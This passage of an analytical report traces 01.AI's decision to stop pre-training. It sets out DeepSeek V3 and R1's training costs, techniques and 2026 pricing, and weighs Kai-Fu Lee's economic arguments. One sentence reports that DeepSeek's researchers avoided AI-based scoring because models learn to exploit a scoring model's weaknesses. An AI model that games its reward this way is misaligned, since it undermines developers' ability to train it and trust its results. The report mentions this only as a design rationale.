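The plan made sense for a company with little money, but it left 01.AI depending on a firm that sold models to the same kind of business customer. It is also unclear how much the laboratory added. Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen2.5-72B, so 01.AI could already use a strong model as a teacher without giving up its staff. The laboratory would offer more than that only if it gave 01.AI access to better models that Alibaba had not released.

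### What 01.AI still meant to train, and when it would stop

In January 2025 Lee said 01.AI had not given up pre-training. He expected the field to split into an expensive race towards AGI, which 01.AI was leaving, and the training of fast, cheap models, which it would continue. "Any future training efforts won't exceed the scale of Yi-Lightning," he told KrASIA. He said new models would be about that size or slightly smaller, because models with three or four billion parameters were too weak for many customers. 01.AI was working on a second version of Yi-Lightning, and Gu Xuemei, one of Lee's senior managers, would oversee training.

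But he added that his rule about not clinging to pre-training once open models were just as good applied to 01.AI too. He thought no open model could yet replace Yi-Lightning at its price and quality. If one ever did, 01.AI would make "pragmatic choices".

This condition is separate from everything Lee said about money. He stated it before R1 existed, and it supplies the step about free models that is missing from the published versions of his 2026 argument.

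01.AI was already close to meeting the condition, as Yi-Lightning's mixed results against Qwen2.5-72B suggest. The full comparison in the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* covers five open-weight models, not including DeepSeek-V3, on eight tests. Yi-Lightning came first on all four tests in which GPT-4o judged the answers, three of them by small margins, but on none of the four that check answers against fixed criteria. Lee could reasonably reply that Yi-Lightning was faster and cheaper to run, but on quality alone, a customer would have had trouble telling whether 01.AI had already met the condition.

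In December Lee had been rather dismissive of open models as a threat. He said in Sun's transcript that they could be very good but not the best, that many were too slow or expensive for businesses, and that few companies had the engineers to adapt one. He bet that in almost 95% of cases a company would do better to pay a model developer for help than to experiment with an open model on its own, and remarked of free software that "you get what you pay for". He was arguing for buying closed models, but his reasoning is at least as good an argument for paying 01.AI to adapt someone else's open model, which is now its business.

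LatePost also asked about DeepSeek, whose V3 model had been out for twelve days. Lee had just said that no Chinese company had a technical lead big enough to put off investors' questions about revenue, and the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek might be the exception. Lee answered that DeepSeek was doing very well and that he had great respect for it, but that its advantages were similar to 01.AI's. Both offered a lot for the price, he said, while the best American models were simply better. He said it remained to be seen whether DeepSeek had any truly exceptional strength.

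## December 2024 to January 2025: what DeepSeek changed in the cost of a model

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 is a general language model that, in DeepSeek's tests, roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 is V3 with further training that makes it work through a problem step by step before answering. V3's final training run cost less than $6 million, which is the best-known fact about the two models.

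### The $5.576 million

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek breaks the cost down by stage, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

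The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 of them, so the $2 rent is an assumed price. Pre-training took about 54 days.

The chip-hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the rule of thumb for pre-training, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of an H800's theoretical maximum with ordinary 16-bit numbers.

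The $5.576 million total covers only the final training run. Directly after giving the figure, DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

A final run in the single-digit millions was nothing new to Lee, since Yi-Lightning's had cost a little over $3 million. But V3 was a better model. It scored 59.1 on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and Yi-Lightning scored 50.9. (The two companies' scores for GPT-4o on this test differ by only two points, so the comparison is roughly fair.)

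### How DeepSeek kept the run cheap

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses about an eighteenth of them for each token. In each layer that uses the design, a router picks 8 of 256 experts, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), and a shared expert processes every token. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have cost about $97 million to pre-train at the same speed, though it would probably have been better.

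DeepSeek also found a gentler way to stop the router from overusing a few experts. The usual penalty for uneven loads interferes with learning because the training software has to trade good predictions against balance. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score, which the software lowers after each training step if the expert had too much work and raises if it had too little. Suppose the router scores expert A at 0.60 and expert B at 0.55 for some token, but A is overloaded. Once A's adjustment has fallen to −0.04 and B's has risen to +0.02, the adjusted scores are 0.56 and 0.57, and the token goes to B. The adjustments affect only the choice of experts, and the model still uses the original scores to combine their outputs. DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

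V3's architecture drew on published work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, traces mixture of experts in language models back to a Google translation system of 2020 and concludes that V3's architecture was not a surprise. DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024, and Yi-Lightning used the same general design.

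**Compressed attention memory** mainly makes the model cheaper to run. Attention is the part of a language model that uses information from earlier text. For every earlier token, the computer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in each layer. DeepSeek's software stores one short summary instead and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed. In a layer with 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, ordinary attention stores 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method stores 576, less than a fiftieth as many, with 512 for the summary and 64 for the token's position. The same chip can then serve more users at once or handle longer documents. DeepSeek has kept shrinking this memory and reports that it is one 437th of the size it was in the company's first model (DeepSeek, 2026).

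8-bit arithmetic saves time in training. Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and a chip can in theory multiply them twice as fast, but each has only 256 possible values. If one number in a table is huge, scaling the whole table to fit it can round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek's engineers therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the numbers in its group.

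DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the H800's limited precision when adding numbers. Each result in the model is a sum of thousands of products, and the chip kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, and kept the calculations most sensitive to rounding errors in 16 or 32 bits. They tested the method by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The training error stayed within 0.25% of that of the same models trained in 16 bits.

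**Overlapping communication with computation** keeps chips from sitting idle. V3's experts are on different machines, which constantly send tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the computation itself, so without the overlap the chips would have been idle about half the time. Lee had described a similar problem in December 2024.

DeepSeek solved this by processing two batches of text together. While one batch's data is travelling, the chip works on the other, so it is rarely idle. The software also limits traffic by sending each token to at most four machines. These measures mattered more to DeepSeek than to American developers, who could buy chips with faster connections.

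DeepSeek does not say how much each technique saved. In theory, 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping could each at most double the speed, so without them the pre-training might have cost up to about $21 million. A start-up that had raised a few hundred million dollars could still have afforded that.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek turned the pre-trained V3 into R1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first did this with a trial model called R1-Zero.

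They gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the software compared each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the others earn nothing, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. (This example ignores a separate reward for formatting the answer properly.) Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the software pushes the model strongly towards the right answers and weakly away from the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

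The standard technique trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. This method uses the group average instead, which is part of why it is cheap. People also didn't have to write out worked solutions, because the program needs only the final answer. Guo and colleagues avoided using another AI model to score the reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses.

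R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and correct mistakes, which nobody had taught it to do. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1, the team added several thousand readable examples at the start, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.

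| Test (higher is better) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

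R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics and was close behind in competition programming, but it answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Reinforcement learning helped most on tasks where a computer could check the answer quickly. It helped less in software engineering, where checking was slow and the team had done little reinforcement learning.

The cost of R1's extra training became public only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the revised paper with a supplement that gave the figures. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total was $294,000. The R1-Zero run generated about 5.3 million answers, at roughly 4 cents each.

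R1 is built on V3's pre-training, so the final training runs for the whole model cost about $5.9 million. Some press reports mistook the $294,000, which excludes that pre-training, for the full cost of building R1. Guo and colleagues argue that the pre-trained model already had the potential to reason and that reinforcement learning brought it out.

### What DeepSeek really spent

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows its total development cost, and neither paper gives it. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's work until DeepSeek took outside investment in 2026.

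SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published the best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's costs on 31 January 2025. It based the estimate on the hardware DeepSeek was thought to have, rather than on the training run. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions made for China. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at another $944 million.

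If the chips last four years, this comes to about $640 million a year, more than a hundred times the cost of V3's final run. But DeepSeek and High-Flyer also used the chips to answer users' questions, train other models and trade, so only part of that cost was for V3. The count of 50,000 is also uncertain, as DeepSeek's V3 report describes no H800s beyond the 2,048 used for the run.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepted the figure for the final run but denied that it changed the economics of language models. He wrote that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. He thought V3 was roughly on that trend.

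Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but a rough calculation supports his point. GPT-4 reportedly cost $80 million to $100 million to train and came out 21 months before V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as the original GPT-4 should have cost about $7 million to $9 million by December 2024. V3 cost a little less than that and was clearly better, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, though probably not by much.

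These estimates don't contradict the $5.576 million figure, because they measure different things. A company thinking of building its own model would want a figure in between, for the cost of getting from nothing to a model like V3. Renting 2,048 H800s for a year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $36 million. The company would also need engineers who knew how to make the techniques work, and DeepSeek lists well over a hundred contributors to R1. Guo and colleagues say they first tried their method on a smaller 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and their cost table leaves those experiments out.

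Other companies may also have borne some of the cost. Guo and colleagues say that V3's pre-training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they didn't deliberately add AI-generated text. They concede that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. If so, V3 benefited from work that OpenAI had paid for, though the value of that benefit can't be calculated.

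DeepSeek could spread its research costs over several models. *Assembly of Experts* counts six DeepSeek models released on V3's architecture by mid-2025. A start-up that built one model and then fell behind would have to recover all its research costs from that model.

### Cheaper to make, and free to download

The falling cost of training was separate from the decision to publish the parameters. DeepSeek could have trained V3 for the same money, kept the parameters private and sold access to the model, as 01.AI did with Yi-Large. A rich company could also have spent $100 million on an equally good model and published its parameters, and customers would have been no worse off than they were with V3.

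Free models had existed for years, but the best closed ones had usually been clearly better. R1 largely closed that gap in reasoning. In late January 2025 it tied with o1 for first place on Chatbot Arena when the ranking was corrected for the length and formatting of answers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

Guo and colleagues also used R1 to teach six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on the 800,000 examples and published the resulting models. A company could therefore have a fairly good reasoning model without doing its own pre-training or reinforcement learning.

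A business can download V3 or R1 for free but still has to pay to run it. Each model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than eight chips, and in practice a business needs two machines with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $280,000 a year, however little its employees use the model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs fits on a single chip, which costs about $17,500 a year. Both are small fractions of the cost of building a model. For firms like 01.AI, being able to download a model for free instead of spending millions of dollars to build one mattered more than the drop in the cost of building one from tens of millions to five million.

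### DeepSeek's prices in 2026

Most customers pay DeepSeek or another company to run the model for them. DeepSeek's prices both rose and fell in 2026, so the "DeepSeek moment" did not start a steady decline in prices.

In April 2026, DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models, V4-Flash (284 billion parameters) and V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). It soon cut V4-Pro's price in a promotion that CloudZero, which helps businesses manage their computing bills, lists as a 75% discount. DeepSeek later advertised the discounted rate as the normal price.

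In August DeepSeek introduced higher prices at busy times. Prices rose by up to 400% for V4-Flash and 1,100% for V4-Pro, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026). These maximums apply to text that the system has recently processed and stored, which had cost almost nothing before. The price of output rose by 125% at quiet times, according to calculations in 北京商报's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026). Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told the newspaper that he had expected prices to at least match those of other Chinese models. He thought the increase was one way to protect service quality as more businesses began to use V4.

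DeepSeek cut prices again on 10 September, when it released V4.1-Flash. The new model has 552 billion parameters but uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The new rates come from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts ...*, and the August rates from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

| From | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
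|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | V4-Flash (preview) | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro (preview, full price) | $1.74 | $3.48 |
| By August 2026 | V4-Pro (discounted) | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| 17 August 2026 | V4-Flash | $0.22 (peak $0.44) | $0.66 (peak $1.32) |
| 17 August 2026 | V4-Pro | $0.66 (peak $1.32) | $1.98 (peak $3.96) |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | $0.15 (peak $0.30) | $0.60 (peak $1.20) |

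The cheapest output now costs about twice what it did in April, but V4.1-Flash is a much better model than the one it replaced. DeepSeek says the new model beats even V4-Pro, and that V4-Pro's users will be moved to it, at the lower price, until a V4.1-Pro is ready. Outside busy hours, input costs about the same as it did with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, when that model's input price of 1 yuan per million tokens set off the price war.

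DeepSeek can't raise its prices very far, because it gives V4.1-Flash away under the MIT licence, which lets other companies sell access to it. On 8 October 2026, the comparison site ModelIndex.ai listed 31 companies selling access in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). One of them, Morph, undercut DeepSeek by charging 2.3 cents per million tokens of input and 42 cents per million tokens of output.

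## Early 2025: 01.AI stops pre-training, and Lee's economic argument

In early January 2025, Lee was still planning a second version of Yi-Lightning. DeepSeek then released R1, and Chinese companies began asking for it by name. By late March, 01.AI had stopped building language models from scratch and was selling software that let offices use DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek is therefore a much more likely cause of this part of the retreat than the transfer of staff to Alibaba.

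### Chief executives ask for DeepSeek

Lee told Bloomberg Television on 20 March that everyone in China had talked about DeepSeek over the New Year holiday, and that chief executives came back to work wanting it in their own companies. The Decoder's summary of an interview Lee gave the South China Morning Post that month dates this demand to late January, but the holiday ran until 4 February, so much of the demand probably came a little later.

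The chief executives soon found that the model alone did little for them. A downloaded model can write and reason, but it has no access to a company's staff records, contracts or sales figures. In 01.AI's transcript of the Bloomberg interview, Lee recalls a chief executive who asked his employees what they used DeepSeek for and learned that they used it for fortune telling.

On 17 March 01.AI launched a platform to fill this gap. It is called Wanzhi in Chinese, and HKTDC, Hong Kong's trade promotion body, lists it in English as the *WorldWise Enterprise LLM Platform*. According to TMTPost's *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption*, it came with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which customers could replace with Qwen or Yi, as well as chips to run the models and web search. 01.AI aimed the standard version at small and medium-sized businesses. Lv (2025), in *China’s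 01.AI Unveils Enterprise LLM Platform for Businesses Seeking to Use DeepSeek*, reported Lee's claim that the package of software and hardware cost less than its main competitors'.

The central part of the platform is retrieval. Suppose an employee asks how much leave she gets after five years. The software rewrites her question in words that the staff handbook is likely to use, searches the company's files for matching passages, and sorts them by relevance. It then gives the best ones to the model, which uses them to answer her question. 01.AI said its rewriting and sorting raised the share of relevant passages found by 60% and accuracy by 30%, though these are the company's own figures from launch day.

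Lee compared DeepSeek's model to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which most people wouldn't know how to use on its own. 01.AI would build the rest, which doesn't require pre-training. He said kernels had become a commodity while Microsoft still "makes a ton of money" from Windows.

The South China Morning Post interview is the clearest evidence that 01.AI had stopped pre-training. Other reports from the same month are vaguer. TMTPost still described light models like Yi-Lightning as the company's focus, and Bloomberg mentioned only that Lee had found trillion-parameter models too expensive. Reuters, in a story The Edge Malaysia carried as *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US to three months* (2025), reported that Lee called investing in proprietary models "courageous" for a start-up and said 01.AI would work on applications instead. Pre-training probably ended between mid-January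 and mid-March, and it may have stopped gradually without a formal decision.

Lee said at the time that 01.AI stopped pre-training because of DeepSeek. He told the South China Morning Post that it had become "imperative" to embrace DeepSeek as "our primary bet". In January he had said that he would stop pre-training if open models became just as good, and R1 was better than anything 01.AI had. But 01.AI had also just sent most of its pre-training staff to Alibaba, and the small team that remained would have struggled to keep up even without R1.

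Lee's account in March 2025 also differs from the one he gave in 2026, when he said DeepSeek had changed the cost structure of training. In March 2025 he talked mostly about customers. That explanation doesn't depend on training costs, since a chief executive who asks for DeepSeek by name doesn't want Yi.

### Hundreds of millions of users

Lee told the South China Morning Post that only companies with hundreds of millions of users could justify pre-training. Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek could justify it, he said, and ByteDance "can just justify it, but the rest of us can't". He told Bloomberg that training costs the same however many people use the model, so a company with a huge number of customers pays very little per customer. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more customers than anybody, he said, and more ways to earn money from them.

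Lee forecast that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive in China, but he was less certain than the headlines suggested. "I'm guessing three," he said, then allowed that there might be room for four. He added that most markets end up with room for only two: a winner who makes a lot of money and a runner-up who breaks even, while "everyone else" dies.

01.AI published a Chinese translation next to the English transcript, and its wording is milder. In it, most companies below second place "cannot be counted as successes", and there may be a fourth or fifth player. Lee says in English that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models", evidently meaning frontier models, but the translation qualifies this with "almost".

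"Almost" was more accurate. That same month, Zhang (2025) reported that Zhipu had raised 4.8 billion yuan, about $660 million, in 93 days. By Lee's own estimate of the cost of very large models, this would pay for two to three years of chips.

Lee wasn't the first to say that China had too many companies building models. In November 2023, more than a year before R1, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the constant rebuilding of base models "an enormous waste of social resources", according to Fortune (2023). In February 2025, Li Feifei, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud (not the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li), predicted that only a handful of companies in the world would continue large-scale pre-training. TMTPost's *AI Enters 'System Battle' Phase, Pretraining to Become an Oligopoly* (2025) reports that he expected it to keep burning money until somebody reached AGI. Both men's companies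 stood to gain if start-ups stopped building their own models and used a bigger company's, and by March so did Lee's.

### Why cheaper training can mean fewer builders

A final run of less than $6 million, like V3's, was well within 01.AI's means. In a January interview that Wallstreetcn carried in English, Lee said the company took in about $14 million in 2024. It had also raised much more from investors. Cost can't have been what stopped 01.AI from building a model like V3. If anything, DeepSeek had just shown the company how to build a better model for not much more than it had spent on Yi-Lightning.

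But DeepSeek had also published the model. Suppose two start-ups each sell a bank a program that checks contracts, for $1 million a year. One uses DeepSeek's free model, and the other spends $6 million training an equally good one. The bank has no reason to pay the second start-up more, so that start-up gains nothing from the $6 million. Even if training were ten times cheaper, it would still waste $600,000.

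A start-up competing with a free model needs a clearly better one to earn its money back. In a post on X that Benzinga reproduced, Lee argued that a 1% difference in performance would hardly justify OpenAI's price when the competition was free. This argument is even stronger for a start-up whose model is no better than DeepSeek's.

Even a clear lead lasts only until somebody publishes a better free model. The start-up then has to train a new one, and between releases it has to pay for chips, experiments and researchers. DeepSeek's cost-saving methods don't help the start-up much, because DeepSeek published them and every competitor can use them. To stay ahead, the start-up has to compete against companies that can spend far more on the same techniques.

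So the saving on a single run matters less than it seems. What the start-up can afford depends on how much extra it earns while it is ahead. As a rough rule, a company breaks even on building its own model if:

customers × extra profit per customer per month × months of lead ≥ cost of the model

"Extra profit" here means the profit beyond what the company would have made by selling the same service with the best free model. If a start-up makes $10 million a year from software that runs on its own model, but would have made $9 million with DeepSeek's, its extra profit is $1 million a year. It could easily count the full $10 million and wrongly conclude that the model has paid for itself.

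### What the figures mean for 01.AI

Yi-Lightning came out 71 days before DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-72B, a free model, already beat it on several tests. But even if Yi-Lightning had been ahead of every free model for those 71 days, its $3 million final training run would have needed to bring in about $1.3 million a month in extra profit to pay for itself. That is more than 01.AI's average monthly revenue in 2024, which was about $1.2 million.

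This accounting is harsh, because 01.AI learned something from building Yi-Lightning and could still sell it after V3 came out. But the $3 million covers only the final training run, so it understates what the model cost to develop.

Very large models were further out of reach. In January, Lee estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 chips would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, about 14 to 21 times 01.AI's revenue of $14 million. His estimate looks high if it covers only chip rental. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the same chips would cost $88 million to $175 million a year, but that is still about 6 to 13 times 01.AI's revenue and more than the company could have paid.

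Even the growth Lee expected would not have covered his chip bill. He expected 01.AI to take in 100 million yuan in the first quarter of 2025, as much as in all of 2024. If it kept that up for a year, revenue would reach about $55 million, and the chip bill would be about four to five times as large. This leaves out 01.AI's other costs, and the company was not yet profitable.

The table uses the break-even rule to illustrate Lee's condition about users. It assumes that staying at the frontier costs $250 million a year, the middle of his range, and that the company keeps its lead all year. The customer numbers are hypothetical.

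| Customers (assumed) | Extra profit needed from each, per year |
|---|---|
| 300 million app users | $0.83 |
| 100 million app users | $2.50 |
| 1 million subscribers | $250 |
| 200 businesses | $1.25 million |

A company like ByteDance might earn another dollar or two per user from advertising if its model were better. The last row is closer to 01.AI's position. In January Lee said the company was discussing contracts worth more than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) each. With 200 contracts of that size, nearly all of each contract's value would have to be extra profit due to the model.

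A business that sells to companies could in principle make up for having few customers by charging high prices. But 01.AI would have needed a model so much better than DeepSeek's that each customer would pay over a million dollars a year for the difference.

### Whether customers will pay for the best model

In March 2025, Lee thought that free models threatened even the leading AI companies. He told Bloomberg that OpenAI had spent $7 billion on operations in 2024 and that DeepSeek had probably needed 2% of that. He doubted that OpenAI's way of working was "even sustainable". He told the South China Morning Post that the American companies were watching their "house of cards" start to fall apart. At a forum in Beijing in late March, he went further and said that "the closed-source route is unsustainable" (Liang and Li, *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu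 Lee*).

By Lee's guess, DeepSeek was spending two percent of $7 billion, or $140 million a year, which is ten times 01.AI's revenue. So even the company he cited as proof that a model could be made cheaply was spending far more than 01.AI could have afforded.

A slightly better model can be worth more than Lee's argument about the 1% difference implies. Suppose a program has to complete 20 steps to file a tax return, and any mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will file 82% of returns correctly, compared with 67% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. A company that files thousands of returns would pay a good deal for the more accurate model.

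By November 2025, Lee had become more sympathetic to OpenAI. In 01.AI's transcript of a second Bloomberg interview, he estimated that OpenAI was taking in $12 billion a year and spending $40 billion. He said this looked like a bad balance sheet, but most of the spending was for future revenue. He added that growth of two, three or five times over the next three years would justify the company's valuation "at some point". He did not say that OpenAI was already worth that valuation.

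The arithmetic is tighter than he made it sound. Revenue would have to multiply by 3.3 to cover the $40 billion, so only the largest of his three multiples would be enough, and only if spending did not rise. If he meant that revenue might double every year, it would reach $96 billion after three years and easily cover the cost.

Lee's estimate of OpenAI's spending had risen almost sixfold since March, from $7 billion to $40 billion, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Yet the spending worried him less. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had kept its customers. It was earning billions of dollars from its models while anyone could download R1 for nothing, so a free model evidently doesn't stop people paying for a better one. A year later Lee told Fortune that American companies had good reasons to spend more, including the need to attract the best researchers and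 give them enough computing power for experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*).

This weakens Lee's March 2025 argument about closed models more than his case for stopping pre-training at 01.AI, because customers may pay a lot for the best model and still pay nothing extra for one that only matches the free ones. In the November interview, he praised "the courage" of smaller companies that chose to compete, as he had in March. But he doubted that any Chinese start-up could raise even a tenth of what OpenAI did, and he expected them to face "an uphill struggle".

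Lee's estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the American ones have also changed. He put the gap at about three months in some core technologies in March 2025, three to six months that November, and six to twelve months for open-weight models in November 2026. If the gap has really grown, a company at the frontier has longer to earn money before free models catch up, and there could be more models that are better than the free ones but not as good as the best. A start-up might sell one of those, but it would first have to raise the money to build it, and Lee thought most start-ups would fail to do that.

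### Smaller and specialised models

Until R1 came out, Lee himself thought a company with little money could train a small model instead. By his own figures, 2,000 chips for a year would have cost only about $24 million.

In a May 2026 interview with the Capgemini Research Institute (2026), Lee compared adapting an open model to adding toppings to a frozen pizza instead of growing the wheat. He said further training an open model costs a few percent of what it costs to train one from scratch, "a few million dollars" instead of hundreds of millions. He recommended that most countries other than the United States and China do this to adapt a model to their own languages, values and laws.

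The comparison holds for frontier models but not for small ones. Yi-Lightning's final run cost about $3 million, so a company can build a modest model from scratch for roughly what Lee says it costs to adapt a leading one. Adapting usually gives a better result because the few million dollars add to everything DeepSeek or Alibaba has already put into the model, including the failed experiments.

That reason doesn't apply where no suitable free model exists. A manufacturer that wants to predict breakdowns from the readings of thousands of factory sensors would get little use from a model trained on web pages. Some customers may also need to know exactly what text a model was trained on, and developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data. A small company could do well in such a niche if DeepSeek and Alibaba were unlikely to enter it. But 01.AI's main customers weren't in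 one, because they wanted an assistant that could read company documents in Chinese.

A better objection is that a company that never pre-trains again may gradually lose the expertise that sets it apart from an ordinary software firm. Asked by the South China Morning Post what 01.AI still had to offer, Lee said it knew how to train and tune a model and how to make it run fast, and that only companies with experience of large language models could make them run fast. 01.AI gained that experience by building its own models. Fine-tuning will preserve some of it, but Lee's calculation of what chips should earn doesn't include any expertise lost, which would be hard to quantify.

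### Users or a rich backer

Lee gave two reasons why he believed DeepSeek could afford to continue. He told the South China Morning Post that it had enough users, and he told Bloomberg that it was "infinitely lasting" because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had enough money to fund it at its current level. DeepSeek certainly had users. Zhang cites figures from the consultancy Roland Berger in which the third most popular Chinese AI app, Moonshot's Kimi, had 36 million fewer monthly users than DeepSeek or ByteDance's Doubao. But free users don't help fund the next model unless the company can make money from them in some other way, as ByteDance can.

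DeepSeek has relied on its rich founder, Liang. Its first round of outside funding, completed in about June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Jiemian News' *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) reports that about 20 billion of this came from Liang and about 10 billion from Tencent. Huxiu published what purports to be a transcript of a meeting with investors that May. In it, Liang says that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover research and all other costs, which implies that DeepSeek wasn't earning that much. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and software transcribed the recording, so some of the figures may be wrong.

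If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek was still not covering its costs more than a year after R1. It couldn't justify building models either under a strict reading of the break-even rule, but its owner wanted to build them and could pay. Lee's condition is therefore about money, and users are only one way of getting it. 01.AI lacked both the users and a backer willing to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

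### Depending on models that other companies give away

In March 2025, Lee was betting mainly on DeepSeek. By November he described 01.AI as "agnostic" between DeepSeek and Qwen and said it would use whichever was best. He compared its position to Nvidia's, which doesn't care which of its customers wins. *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*, a transcript by the blogger mvark (2025), also quotes him as saying, "We never have to pay DeepSeek or Alibaba." 01.AI's own transcript leaves that sentence out, perhaps because Alibaba is one of the company's investors.

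Being able to switch suppliers protects 01.AI if one falls behind or changes its terms, although it has to tune and test its software again after each switch. DeepSeek also can't take back a model that 01.AI has already downloaded under the MIT licence. But if DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing new models, the ones 01.AI had would go out of date. It could keep running them for years while competitors sold much better ones.

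Bloomberg's interviewer asked Lee who would pay for new models if everybody gave them away. He said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu would, because AI was fundamental to their main businesses in shopping, search and social media. That is a good reason for them to keep building models, but it doesn't explain why they would keep publishing them. Lee described the Chinese approach as "let's share for now, and we'll see what happens".

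Lee gave more reason for doubt in November 2026, when he told Fortune that Chinese companies were "born to make money" and that competition, not a government plan, had led them to publish their models. If so, they may stop publishing them if doing so becomes unprofitable. Lee also expected the number of companies building models in China to shrink to about three, which would reduce the competition that he credits with keeping models free.

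However, a single company is enough to keep the supply going. A developer in second place has good reason to publish its model because a free rival makes it harder for the leader to charge. Alibaba can also earn money by renting out the computers customers use to run Qwen. In the unconfirmed transcript, Liang promises that DeepSeek's strongest models will stay open and says that sharing makes AGI more likely. He also says he wants only a reasonable profit, with prices set to recover hardware costs in ten months.

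Liang may not be able to keep that promise alone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek had begun preparing for a stock market listing and might file that year. Its new shareholders may ask why it gives away its most valuable product. If DeepSeek and the others stopped giving their models away, 01.AI would have to pay a competitor for access or resume pre-training without most of the people who used to do it.

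## 2025 to December 2026: the rivals that kept training their own models

Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun faced the same shock as 01.AI in January 2025 but kept pre-training models. Baichuan, the remaining AI Tiger on TechNode's list, stopped competing to build general-purpose models, according to 郭添's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). In March 2025, Lee said that nobody wanted to fund frontier models and forecast three Chinese survivors, none of which was among the four that continued.

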